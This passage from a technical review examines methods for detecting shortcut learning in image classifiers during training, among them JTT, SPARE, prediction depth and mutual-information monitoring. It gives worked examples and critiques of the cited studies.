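Most of the tests in the previous section require someone to have already thought of the cue. The frequency analysis did not, but its early signal could only flag whole classes. Other methods use individual training examples. If a network learns a shortcut first, for a while it should get the majority right and the minority wrong, or at least give the two groups different scores. The examples it does poorly on would then point to the shortcut even if nobody has labelled it.

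These methods are mainly meant for repair, by identifying probable minority examples and then retraining with more weight on them, so papers usually report worst-group accuracy after the second round of training. For early detection, it matters more which examples the method flags and when it flags them.

### Two early methods

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) builds on the observation that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. The researchers coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit agreed in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on such images from the start. When the researchers instead trained a network to name the colour, making the digit the spurious feature, it scored 99.97%.

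In the harmful case, the loss on majority examples quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on minority examples rose at first and began to fall only once the majority loss was near zero. In the harmless case, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. The rise is a clear early sign of a shortcut, but plotting the curves requires knowing which images belong to the minority.

Learning from Failure tries to exploit this trace without that knowledge, by training two networks side by side. The first should rely on the shortcut as much as possible. Its loss function multiplies each example's usual gradient by *p*^*q*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives the correct label and *q* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *q* = 0.7, an example with *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one with *p* = 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the network mostly strengthens what it already gets right. The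 second network weights each example by

weight = loss in first network / (loss in first network + loss in second network)

An example with a loss of 3.0 in the first network and 0.5 in the second gets a weight of 0.86, while one with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 gets 0.09. The second network is therefore trained mostly on examples where the first has a high loss. On coloured digits with an agreement rate of 99.5%, conflict accuracy rose from 28.2% with ordinary training to 63.5% with this weighting.

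Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) simplified the idea in *Just Train Twice*. Their method, JTT, trains an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs and collects every training example that the network misclassifies. It then trains a new network on data in which those examples appear many times. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which sounds like very good detection. But waterbirds on land are only one of the two minority groups. From the published figures for each group, we can roughly reconstruct the whole error set:

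| Group | Training images | Images in JTT's error set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 3,498 | about 4 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 184 | about 69 |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 56 | about 49 |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,057 | about 136 |

More than half of the flagged images are waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network got these wrong because waterbirds are fairly rare in the training set. JTT flagged about 118 of the 240 images in the two minority groups, a recall of 49%, and about 46% of all the images it flagged came from those groups. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern on CelebA, where JTT's groups followed hair colour, which is the label, more closely than gender.

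Two further experiments show why better accuracy after retraining is weak evidence that a method has detected the shortcut. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the improvement came from giving a rare class more weight. When they replaced every flagged image with a random one from the same group, accuracy hardly changed (86.0%), so the improvement depended on the mix of groups in the error set rather than on the particular images.

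### SPARE, step by step

SPARE, the algorithm that Yang and colleagues built on their separation theorem, uses the network's scores instead of its errors. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network briefly, for one or two epochs if it starts from pretrained parameters.
2. Take the examples of one class and record the network's full list of output scores for each. (On CelebA, the researchers used the activations just before the output layer because this worked better.)
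3. Group these examples with a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means, which puts examples with similar scores together.
4. Choose the number of clusters by silhouette score, and repeat for every class.
5. Continue training on batches that draw more often from the small clusters.

The silhouette score of an example compares *a*, its average distance to the rest of its own cluster, with *b*, its average distance to the nearest other cluster:

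silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 2, the score is 0.9. An average near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart.

In the last step, SPARE samples each example with probability proportional to 1/(size of its cluster) raised to a power. Suppose a class splits into clusters of 900 and 100. With a power of 1, half of the sampled examples come from each cluster. With a power of 2, 90% come from the small cluster, and with a power of 3, almost 99% do. SPARE uses a power of 1 when the silhouette score is at least 0.9. When the score is lower, it uses 2 or 3 (the score does not determine which), presumably because a badly separated small cluster still contains many majority examples.

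The worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs in SPARE's case, were:

| Dataset | When SPARE formed its groups | Ordinary training | JTT | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (five classes) | epoch 2 of 20 | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Waterbirds | epoch 2 of 300 | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | epoch 1 of 50 | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| UrbanCars | epoch 2 of 300 | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% |

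At a batch size of 128, the second epoch on Waterbirds ends after about 75 of the run's more than 11,000 training steps. Clustering took 0.07 seconds, so it would be fast enough to repeat at every checkpoint. The groups appear long before matched accuracy shows any sign of the shortcut. It is less clear whether they appear before conflict accuracy would reveal it, since a network that scores the two groups very differently may already be misclassifying the minority group.

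UrbanCars is the hardest of these tests because it has two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, match the label in 95% of the training images. JTT tended to reduce reliance on one shortcut but increase reliance on the other. When it used errors from epoch 1, a misleading background lowered the final network's accuracy by 8.1 points and a misleading object lowered it by 13.3. With errors from epoch 2, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points. Errors from neighbouring checkpoints can therefore point to different shortcuts.

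With SPARE, accuracy fell by 5.3 and 3.1 points for the two cues separately, and by 8.9 points for both together. The table lists SPARE's worst-group accuracy as 76.9%, but subtracting 8.9 points from its average accuracy of 96.6%, as the paper's definition requires, gives 87.7%. Both figures are well above JTT's worst-group accuracy.

Yang and colleagues tested how much of SPARE's advantage comes from better detection by running JTT's repair step on SPARE's groups. This gave 86.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 83.1% for JTT with its own groups. SPARE's groups therefore added 3.1 points, and its sampling method added another 5.4. Both results with JTT's repair step had a spread of about 3.5 points across runs, so the gain from detection could be chance. In the same paper, SPARE wrongly placed fewer minority examples in the majority than JTT did, which is more direct evidence that it finds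 the groups better.

### A cue that nobody had labelled

The benchmarks all contain shortcuts that their designers added or already knew about. For a more realistic test, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, frogs and insects. They inspected the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 of a 90-epoch run. The network was misclassifying many frogs as insects, and at epoch 8 the insect images had split into two visibly different clusters, one full of green leaves. Heat maps suggested that the network still used the leaves at the end of training.

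This is one of the better examples of early detection without a known cue, because nobody had suspected green leaves beforehand and the network still had more than 80 epochs of training left. Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps can highlight cues that a network ignores, but the misclassified frogs are separate evidence that leaves affected the predictions.

However, a person had to find the leaves. The silhouette score compares a cluster with its nearest neighbour, so it can be used to choose between two clusters and three, but not to determine that a class has only one. SPARE therefore split all nine classes. In each, the network correctly classified 99% or 100% of one cluster but much less of the other, from 9% for cats to 64% for dogs. A split alone can't show that there is a shortcut, because SPARE would split every class with or without one. Detecting a shortcut would require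 a threshold, for example one based on the silhouette scores of control networks trained on data without the shortcut.

After finding the cue, the researchers labelled the backgrounds of the insect and frog images by hand and checked what share of the minority images each method had found. Recall was 92.8% for SPARE, 82.6% for JTT and 78.8% for EIIL, another method whose groups closely follow the network's errors. Recall tends to rise with the number of images a method flags, and SPARE put 7,026 insects in its second cluster, compared with 4,888 for EIIL. Without precision figures, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better detection.

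The evidence of repair is weaker. Accuracy on the insect minority rose from 91.7% to 92.9%, and accuracy on the frog minority from 80.8% to 92.3%. All the published frog figures are multiples of 1/26, so this group probably had 26 test images. If so, the 11.5-point gain means that only three more images were classified correctly.

### Choosing the moment to look

All of these methods depend on examining the network at the right time. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse when it trained for much less or much more. If the first network trains for too long, it also fits the minority examples, and its error set shrinks towards zero.

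Stopping too soon also fails, because the errors don't yet identify the minority. LaBonte and Muthukumar therefore suggest that JTT's first stage must last at least as long as their Phase I. SPARE's clusters can in principle form sooner, since they don't depend on errors.

Researchers usually use group labels to find the right epoch. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT, including its stopping epoch, for worst-group accuracy on a validation set with known groups. When they tuned it for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, below ordinary training in both cases. With the same change in tuning, Learning from Failure fell to 44.1% on Waterbirds and 24.4% on CelebA. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled validation images, but half as many gave only 76.0%. Labelling even a small set this way requires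 already knowing which cue to label.

Yang and colleagues also used group labels on the benchmarks. They clustered the validation images at each early epoch and chose the epoch where the clusters best matched the known groups. This relies less on labels than JTT does, since the search covers only an epoch or two and doesn't require training a second network each time. Still, the benchmark results show that the clusters match the groups at an epoch chosen using the group labels. Restricted ImageNet had no such labels, so the researchers compared epochs by the final network's average test accuracy, which barely changed with the choice of epoch.

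More recent work has not removed this dependence. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that methods that infer training groups from errors or clusters still need validation labels to specify which bias to address. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) need group labels.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids choosing an epoch by waiting until training has finished. The method blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. On Waterbirds, it flagged about 70% of each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Recall was 70.4% and precision was 36.6%. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%.

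Kumar argues that the network memorises minority images one by one, which makes its predictions for them fragile. A simpler possibility is that the blur hides much of the bird but leaves the background recognisable, because it removes fine detail and keeps broad colours. The network's prediction would then tend to change for any image whose correct answer depends on the bird, whether or not the network had memorised it. The evidence comes from one dataset and one run. Preliminary results suggest that the signal is weaker at earlier checkpoints, so it would be little use as an early warning.

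### When the early network does not reveal the minority

Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when the shortcut is not much easier than the core feature. They paused training after every epoch, ran the group-finding step of several methods, and compared the examples each method flagged with the true minority. Their main measure was the Jaccard score, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If a method flags 150 examples and 80 of them belong to a minority of 100, the score is 80/170 = 0.47.

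JTT and SPARE recovered the minority well on parity data and on benchmarks with a similarly easy shortcut. On two harder datasets, the highest Jaccard score at any epoch was below 0.5. One dataset paired a shortcut staircase of degree 10 with a core staircase of degree 14, at an agreement rate of 90%. The other was a version of Dominoes in which the network had to tell cats from dogs in one half of the image while the other half showed a truck or a car, at an agreement rate of 95%.

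A score below 0.5 need not make a method useless. By the reconstruction above, JTT's error set on Waterbirds had a Jaccard score of only about 0.31, and retraining on it still helped a great deal. What happened after retraining is stronger evidence. The table converts the published correlations into accuracy, averaged over equally large groups:

| Training | Staircase | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|
| Data without a shortcut | 88% | 85% |
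| Ordinary training with the shortcut | 78% | 69% |
| After repair with inferred groups | 35–64% | 39–58% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 81% | 78% |

Networks repaired with the inferred groups did worse than networks with no repair. The last row shows that the networks had learned a good deal about the core feature, so the problem was probably the groups and the heavy weight on them. Qiu and colleagues also made the tests easier for methods that rank examples by loss by flagging exactly as many examples as the minority contained, a number nobody would know in practice. The methods also did poorly on the study's real datasets, though the labels there are sometimes ambiguous, so the true groups are less certain.

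### Examples that are hard for other reasons

An example can be hard for a network to fit because its label is wrong. Earlier work found that networks learn common patterns first and fit randomly labelled examples later. Networks also fit minority examples late, a parallel that Nam and colleagues noticed, so timing alone can't distinguish minority examples from mislabelled ones.

Wrong labels can quickly swamp an error set. Suppose a network uses only the background to classify 10,000 images into two classes, and 500 of the images are in the minority. If 2% of the labels are wrong, its errors consist of 490 correctly labelled minority images, which the method is looking for, and 190 mislabelled majority images. The minority images then make up 72% of the error set. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the counts are 450 and 950, and the share falls to 32%. The error set also omits mislabelled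 minority images, because their wrong labels agree with the background.

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that wrong labels do particular damage when they are concentrated in the minority groups, even to a method designed to cope with label noise. Their approach gives more weight to training images that resemble a small reference set with clean labels and known groups, instead of using early errors. This avoids confusing mislabeled images with minority-group images, but it only works for someone who can already label the cue.

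It might help to find the wrong labels first. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the gradients of individual examples to flag those that would fit better under the label of the nearest other class. On a set of noisy human labels for CIFAR-10, this separated wrong from right labels with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, even after the network had fitted nearly all the wrong ones. Using the loss instead gave an AUC of at most 0.76. But in a network that relies on the background, a waterbird on land might fit better as a "landbird", so such a filter could remove the examples that reveal the shortcut.

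Rare classes cause similar confusion. Restricted ImageNet has 147,873 training images of dogs and 6,500 of cats. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the error-based EIIL flagged 92% of the cats and 2% of the dogs. Most of those cats were probably hard to classify because the training set had few of them, regardless of background. SPARE was less extreme, but it still flagged about half of the cats and only 12% of the dogs.

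Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, object to giving each example a single difficulty score, because one number can't express both how easy a bird is to recognise and whether its background is misleading. In their theoretical model, the network relies mainly on the background early in training, under much the same size condition as in Yang and colleagues' theorem. Every majority example then has an expected loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of a coin-flip guess, and every minority example has one above it, regardless of how clearly the bird is visible.

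This makes the minority easier to find, because the score mostly reflects the background. When Fazla and Hashemi trained a network on the 10% of Waterbirds images with the highest scores on EL2N, a common measure of prediction error, worst-group accuracy was 88.1%. Training on the lowest-scoring 10% gave 39.9%. The same approach did much worse on Colored MNIST (52.7%) and a version of UrbanCars (28.5%).

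Their alternative trains two networks in turn. The first trains on all the examples, but after each epoch they set each example's weight to exp(−loss/median loss), so that easy examples count for more and the network relies more on the shortcut. They then freeze it and train a second network, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second's outputs. Since the first network already covers the shortcut, the second has to learn something else to lower the loss. Each example's two scores are its average losses over training, one from each network. A training set chosen with both scores, again 10% of the data, gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds, 83.4% on Colored MNIST and 84.3% on the UrbanCars version.

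To check that the second score measures the difficulty of the bird, Fazla and Hashemi compared it with scores from a network trained on birds without backgrounds. For the 100 images with the highest second scores, the two lists of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918, out of a maximum of 1. This is weaker support for using two scores than the accuracy results, because lists of positive numbers always have a fairly high cosine similarity. Two unrelated lists spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75, and selecting only the highest scores raises the figure further because those scores vary less.

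Accuracy comparisons between papers need some caution, though. Learning from Failure has a worst-group accuracy of 77.0% on Colored MNIST in Fazla and Hashemi's table, but Yang and colleagues report 0.0% at the same agreement rate. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 57.3% in Kumar's experiment, 62.6% in Yang and colleagues' and 72.6% in Liu and colleagues'. This spread is larger than the difference between many of the repair methods.

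## Prediction depth and mutual information as warning signals

Two research groups have proposed measures for detecting shortcut learning during training without anyone having to identify the shortcut cue. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, count how many layers a network needs before its prediction settles. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, estimate how much information about the input the network keeps. In both cases the warning sign is that the task looks too easy, either because predictions settle after very few layers or because the network discards almost everything in the image.

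### How many layers an answer takes

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced prediction depth to measure how hard an individual example is for a network. In each layer, they find the 30 training images whose activations are closest to the example's and take the most common label among them as that layer's guess. The prediction depth is the earliest layer whose guess matches that of every later layer.

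In this invented example, a network with four layers classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. The table shows the number of votes for "waterbird" among 29 neighbours, the neighbourhood size that Murali and colleagues use.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 10 | 21 | 26 | 29 | 2 |
| Image B | 22 | 9 | 20 | 27 | 3 |
| Image C | 19 | 15 | 16 | 21 | undefined |

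For image A, the guess is "landbird" in layer 1 and "waterbird" from layer 2 onwards, so the depth is 2. For image B, the guess matches the final answer in layer 1 but not in layer 2, so the depth is 3. Image C has a majority for "waterbird" in every layer, but two of the votes are close. For half-trained networks, Murali and colleagues added a rule that the depth is undefined if the vote in any of the last three layers is within 10 percentage points of an even split (here, 12 to 17 votes).

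Baldock and colleagues found that average prediction depth in trained networks was lowest for the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, higher for CIFAR-10 and highest for the 100-class CIFAR-100. Networks also tended to learn low-depth images early. In VGG16, a standard convolutional network, the correlation between an image's depth and the training step at which its prediction stopped changing was between 0.70 and 0.83, depending on the dataset. Held-out images with low depth were also more likely to be classified correctly. Low depth is therefore normally a good sign when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so a method that uses it as a warning has to distinguish low depth caused by a shortcut from low depth that is harmless.

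### Easier than the core feature

Murali and colleagues start from three premises: a spurious feature harms a network only if it is easier for that network to learn than the core feature; early layers tend to learn easy features, and later layers harder ones; and networks learn easy features earlier in training. If all three are true, a harmful spurious feature should be visible in the shallow layers of an early checkpoint.

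Murali and colleagues illustrate the first premise with the task of telling even digits from odd ones. In their example, every odd digit in the training set has a prime number in the corner of the image, and every even digit has a non-prime. The corner predicts the label perfectly, but recognising primes is harder than telling odd from even, so the network should ignore it. A white patch would be much easier to use. Ease also depends on the network. If only the patch's position reveals the label, a network that ignores position can't use it. They therefore call a spurious feature harmful for a given network if breaking its link with the label would make the training task harder for that network.

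They tested the premise on two-class Dominoes images, with the spurious feature in the top half and the core feature in the bottom half. Each half predicted the label perfectly. They trained a ResNet18 four times on each pairing, then blacked out the top half and measured how well the network classified the images from the core half alone. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The numbers in brackets are mean prediction depths.

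| Spurious half | Core half | Matched accuracy | Core-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with a patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

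When the spurious half was harder, the network could classify almost every image from the core half. When the spurious half was easier, accuracy fell to about chance, except in the last row, where the standard deviation between runs was 20 points. The depths in that pairing are only 1.1 layers apart, compared with 1.7 and 2.8 in the other two pairings with an easy shortcut. Murali and colleagues explain that when two features are about equally difficult, the random starting point decides which one the network uses. If so, prediction depth would be a poor guide when the two depths are close.

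Core-only accuracy is also a lenient test of harm, with the same weakness as Burgert and colleagues' suppression tests. Testing on conflict images, such as a coat paired with the wrong digit, would show whether the "benign" features had no influence.

### Shallow peaks within two epochs

To test whether prediction depth can reveal a shortcut, Murali and colleagues trained VGG16 on all ten KMNIST classes with a white patch whose position indicated the class. The mean prediction depth was 1.06, compared with 5.25 for a network trained without the patch. On clean images, the network trained with the patch had an accuracy of about 8%, no better than guessing, while the other network's accuracy was about 98%.

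They then studied chest X-rays using a deeper network, DenseNet-121. In two datasets, most of the diseased and healthy images came from different archives, so the network could use an image's source as a shortcut, as in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study. The prediction depths in both networks were heavily concentrated in layers 1 to 4.

The NIH X-rays contain a naturally occurring shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a network can learn to spot patients who have already been treated. Murali and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.94 when the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. The dataset has no labels for drains, so the labels came from another network trained on a different archive. The result closely matches an earlier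 finding by Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) examined the same shortcut in networks trained on CheXpert, another collection of X-rays. However, the disease may also be more or less visible in patients with drains than in those without, so the drains may not account for the whole gap.

At the end of epoch 1, the distribution of the NIH network's prediction depths had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 hardly changed during the rest of training, while the peak at layer 88 grew as images with previously undefined depths settled there. In the initial layers, Grad-CAM, a type of attribution map, highlighted chest drains and irrelevant marks. On the other datasets with spurious features, a high peak at shallow depths was visible by epoch 2.

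This is early in the run, but Murali and colleagues didn't measure how much earlier the peaks reveal the problem than another check would. They already knew about the drains when they looked at the peaks, and they don't compare the peaks with AUC split by drain status at each epoch. The split AUC might also have shown the problem at epoch 1.

A further experiment used photographs of cows and birds in which the background, grass or water, matched the label in 90% of images. A ResNet-18's prediction depths peaked at layer 1, and its accuracy was 97.2% on the training data and 59.9% on test images with the correlation reversed. When the researchers balanced the backgrounds in the training data, the depths moved towards later layers and test accuracy rose to 80.2%. The first network relied on the background, but less than its peak might suggest, since a network that used only the background would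 have scored 10% or less on the reversed images.

Murali and colleagues link depth to usable information, which measures how much a particular kind of model can learn about the label from the input. This differs from mutual information, which stays the same even if someone encrypts the image so that no network could read it. For one example, the usable information in bits is

log₂(probability of the correct label, given the input) − log₂(probability of the correct label, without the input)

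With two equally common classes, a model without the input gives each label a probability of 0.5. If seeing the image raises the probability of the correct label to 0.9, the image supplies 0.85 bits of information about the label. If a patch in the image raises that probability to 0.99, the image supplies 0.99 bits.

On the NIH data, the average uncertainty left after seeing the image was 0.117 bits when every sick patient had a drain and 0.232 bits when none did. Mean depth was 53.4 layers in the first case and 75.3 in the second. Murali and colleagues also prove that a large enough difference in depth implies more usable information. Their bounds give this result only if the difference is greater than the number of layers between the deeper level and the output, so a small shift towards shallow layers is not enough.

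### Shallow peaks without a shortcut

Suppose an 18-layer network classifies cows and birds by the animal alone, although the background matches the label in 90% of the images. Its activations group the images by background colour up to layer 9 and by animal from layer 10 onwards. When the background matches the label, the class guessed from these groups is the same at every layer, so the prediction depth is 1. For the other 10% of images, it is 10. The plot of prediction depths therefore has a large peak at layer 1, even though the background has no effect on the network's predictions.

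Prediction depth can raise a false alarm because it uses nearest neighbours to measure what can be decoded from a layer, not what the output depends on. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour from untrained networks, so a peak at low prediction depth might exist before training starts. The balanced cow and bird experiment doesn't rule this out, because balancing the data changed both the network and the training images that serve as neighbours. Background colour no longer helps to predict the label from those neighbours.

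Some of the signal comes from the data. Murali and colleagues also trained a set of simple linear models on KMNIST, and the average uncertainty of their predictions was 0.107 with the patch and 1.04 without it. The patch was therefore detectable without looking inside VGG16. The same approach failed on chest drains, even with a convolutional layer added. Such a small model reached an AUC of only 0.58 when trained specifically to detect drains, so drains are easy to detect only in comparison with a collapsed lung.

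Early checkpoints also exaggerate shallow peaks because most images that need many layers have no defined depth yet, so those with a defined depth are disproportionately shallow. Baldock and colleagues' correlations suggest that this happens on ordinary datasets too. A peak at epoch 1 is therefore informative only when compared with the same epoch of a run without the shortcut.

Murali and colleagues do not fix a threshold in advance or report a false alarm rate, and judging by their results, a single threshold would be hard to choose. An alarm for any mean depth below 3 would catch the KMNIST patch (1.1), but it would also flag a network telling ordinary zeros from ones (2.2). It would miss the NIH network, whose mean depth was 53.4 even when every sick patient had a drain. Depth also depends on how the network is trained. When Baldock and colleagues used full-batch training, a very small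 learning rate and a loss that does not reward confidence, the network separated the classes only in its last layers.

Murali and colleagues rely on judgement rather than a threshold. They consider a shallow peak suspicious if the task is difficult, for example because radiologists find it hard, and then use Grad-CAM to look for the cause. But a task that is difficult for people may have a legitimate easy solution for a network, or the reverse, and the researchers themselves define difficulty relative to the model. The Grad-CAM step also requires the method to be reliable and someone to recognise a highlighted region as irrelevant. This can work for a drain or a mark outside the lungs, but less well for a subtle difference in lung texture.

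Prediction depth gives repeatable results. The datasets ranked in the same order by mean depth across four random starts, and using anywhere from 5 to 30 neighbours made little difference. A team that trains similar networks on similar data could therefore learn what a normal depth plot looks like and investigate plots that differ from it.

### Shortcuts at other depths

Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, developed prediction depth into a more formal test. They trained one network on medical images with a synthetic shortcut, such as a small red square or a semi-opaque line, and another on images without it. They used a statistical test to compare the two networks' mean depths on the same test images. The shortcut was equally common in both classes of these images, so it no longer indicated the right answer on nearly every image. This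 removes much of the coincidence in the cow and bird example.

The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that the comparison needs a dataset without the shortcut. The comparison's value for natural shortcuts is still unknown. Balancing the test images also requires knowing the cue, so this more careful version of prediction depth loses the main advantage of the original and has to be judged against conflict accuracy.

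Later studies suggest that shortcuts do not always appear in early layers. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) fitted a small classifier to each of several layers after training. Shortcuts that covered the whole image were visible in the earliest layers, but localised ones appeared only in later layers. Chest drains and hospital tags are localised, so monitoring only the first few layers could miss them. The KMNIST patch was also localised but still produced a peak at layer 1, perhaps because it stands out strongly in an image of only 28 × 28 pixels.

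Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage a shortcut does. They trained pairs of networks that shared some blocks of layers. The remaining blocks learned from clean data in one network and from data with a shortcut in the other. They tested four kinds of network on Waterbirds, CelebA and CIFAR-10 with a digit added as a watermark. No single block accounted for the shortcut. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers by losing the core feature. Prediction depth could reflect the encoding, but it can't directly show that a deep layer has lost a core feature, such as the bird's shape in Waterbirds.

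Where fine-tuned networks encoded the spurious feature also varied a great deal, and the dataset and kind of network explained 87.0% of that variation. A normal depth plot for one kind of network may therefore be of little use for another. *SpurAudio* (2026) found a similar spread across layers in audio classifiers. Changing the background sound lowered a ResNet12's accuracy by 5 to 8 points when measured after the first block and by about 10 points at the final layer. The shortcut was therefore detectable early in the network, but measurements there underestimated its effect.

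These later studies mostly examine where shortcuts are located in fully trained networks. They test the premise about shallow layers but not the claim that a peak at epoch 1 or 2 predicts how the fully trained network will behave.

### Mutual information and infinitely wide networks

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a network's representation only separates 1,000 equally likely images into two equal groups, it carries 1 bit of information about the input image. If it distinguishes all 1,000, it carries about 10 bits. Adnan and colleagues reasoned that a network using a shortcut can ignore nearly everything else in the image, so the mutual information between the input and the representation should fall when the network adopts the shortcut.

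This quantity is usually too hard to calculate for an ordinary network. Adnan and colleagues instead used an infinite collection of infinitely wide networks with different random starting parameters. How such a network learns depends on its neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. At infinite width, the kernel stays fixed throughout training. The outputs for each image then follow a bell curve, with exact formulas for its centre and spread at every moment. These formulas give an upper limit on the mutual information.

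The method therefore shows how an idealised network would learn from the same data, rather than monitoring the actual network during training. It can't detect that one ResNet picked up a shortcut while another with a different random initialisation or learning rate did not.

In the main experiment, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and every even training digit had a small white patch in one corner. The mutual information rose at first and then fell sharply. Around the time the mutual information began to fall, the loss on images without patches stopped falling and began to rise. Adnan and colleagues concluded that the network had passed through better solutions before it came to rely on the shortcut.

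They also varied the share of even digits with a patch from 50% to 100%. The more reliable the patch, the lower the final mutual information. But mutual information fell sharply only when the patch was a perfect shortcut, not when 80% or 90% of even digits had it. If odd and even digits are equally common, those two settings have agreement rates of 90% and 95%. The clearest warning sign was therefore missing at the agreement rate of Waterbirds, where shortcuts already do serious damage.

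Adnan and colleagues also tested a more natural shortcut, training a network to predict gender from CelebA photographs in which all the men had black hair and all the women had blond hair. Mutual information levelled off, while in a run without the shortcut it kept rising to a higher value. This experiment used only 100 training images. Like the study of prediction depth, it compared curves with and without a known shortcut and did not test a threshold chosen in advance, so someone without a shortcut-free run for comparison could not tell that the mutual information was low.

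### Which came first, the digit or the patch?

The patch experiment seems to contradict the theory that networks learn the shortcut first, since the network initially improved on clean images. But that improvement says little about the order of learning. Suppose the correct score is +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. The digit's shape contributes *a* in the right direction, and the patch contributes +*b* when present and −*b* when absent. On clean images, which have no patch, an even digit scores *a* − *b* and an odd one −*a* − *b*. The average squared error is then

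loss on clean images = (1 − *a*)² + *b*²

Now let the patch contribute four times as much as the shape at every stage:

| Stage | Shape (*a*) | Patch (*b*) | Loss on clean images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% (guessing) |
| Early | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 50% |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 50% |
| End | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 50% |

The loss first falls and then rises, as in Adnan and colleagues' experiment, even though the shortcut contributes more than shape from the first step and the network labels every clean digit as odd. At first both contributions are tiny and *b*² is negligible, so learning anything about shape lowers the loss. The published curve could therefore come from a network that learned the digits first or from one that favoured the patch throughout. Adding the patch to odd digits at every stage of training and recording how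 the output changed would distinguish the two.

The network also possibly did learn some of the digits' shape first. In Yang and colleagues' theory, a feature's size matters most early in training, and its noise matters more later. A small patch has little effect on the early gradient, but it looks the same in every image, so the network could come to rely on it as it approaches its best fit.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, provide some evidence for the importance of size. They also use the neural tangent kernel, which they break down into separate patterns that the network learns at different speeds. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error for pattern *i* after time *t* is

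error(*t*) = error(0) × e^(−ηλ*ᵢt*)

where η is the learning rate and λ*ᵢ* is the pattern's eigenvalue, a measure of its strength in the kernel. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue reaches the same percentage reduction in error in a tenth of the time. On digits with a 3 × 3 corner patch, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues concentrated on the patch, which fits a shortcut-first account. When the researchers varied the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, larger patches matched the fast-learning patterns better. A small enough patch could therefore come after some features of the digits, even in the same kind of idealised network.

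Lim and colleagues turned this match into a measure that also works on ordinary networks. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the measure was higher for the shortcut than for the true label. However, they had to identify the shortcut by hand from the network's test predictions before calculating the measure. They also found that a strong shortcut can keep the measure from detecting a weaker one.

### The dispute over compression

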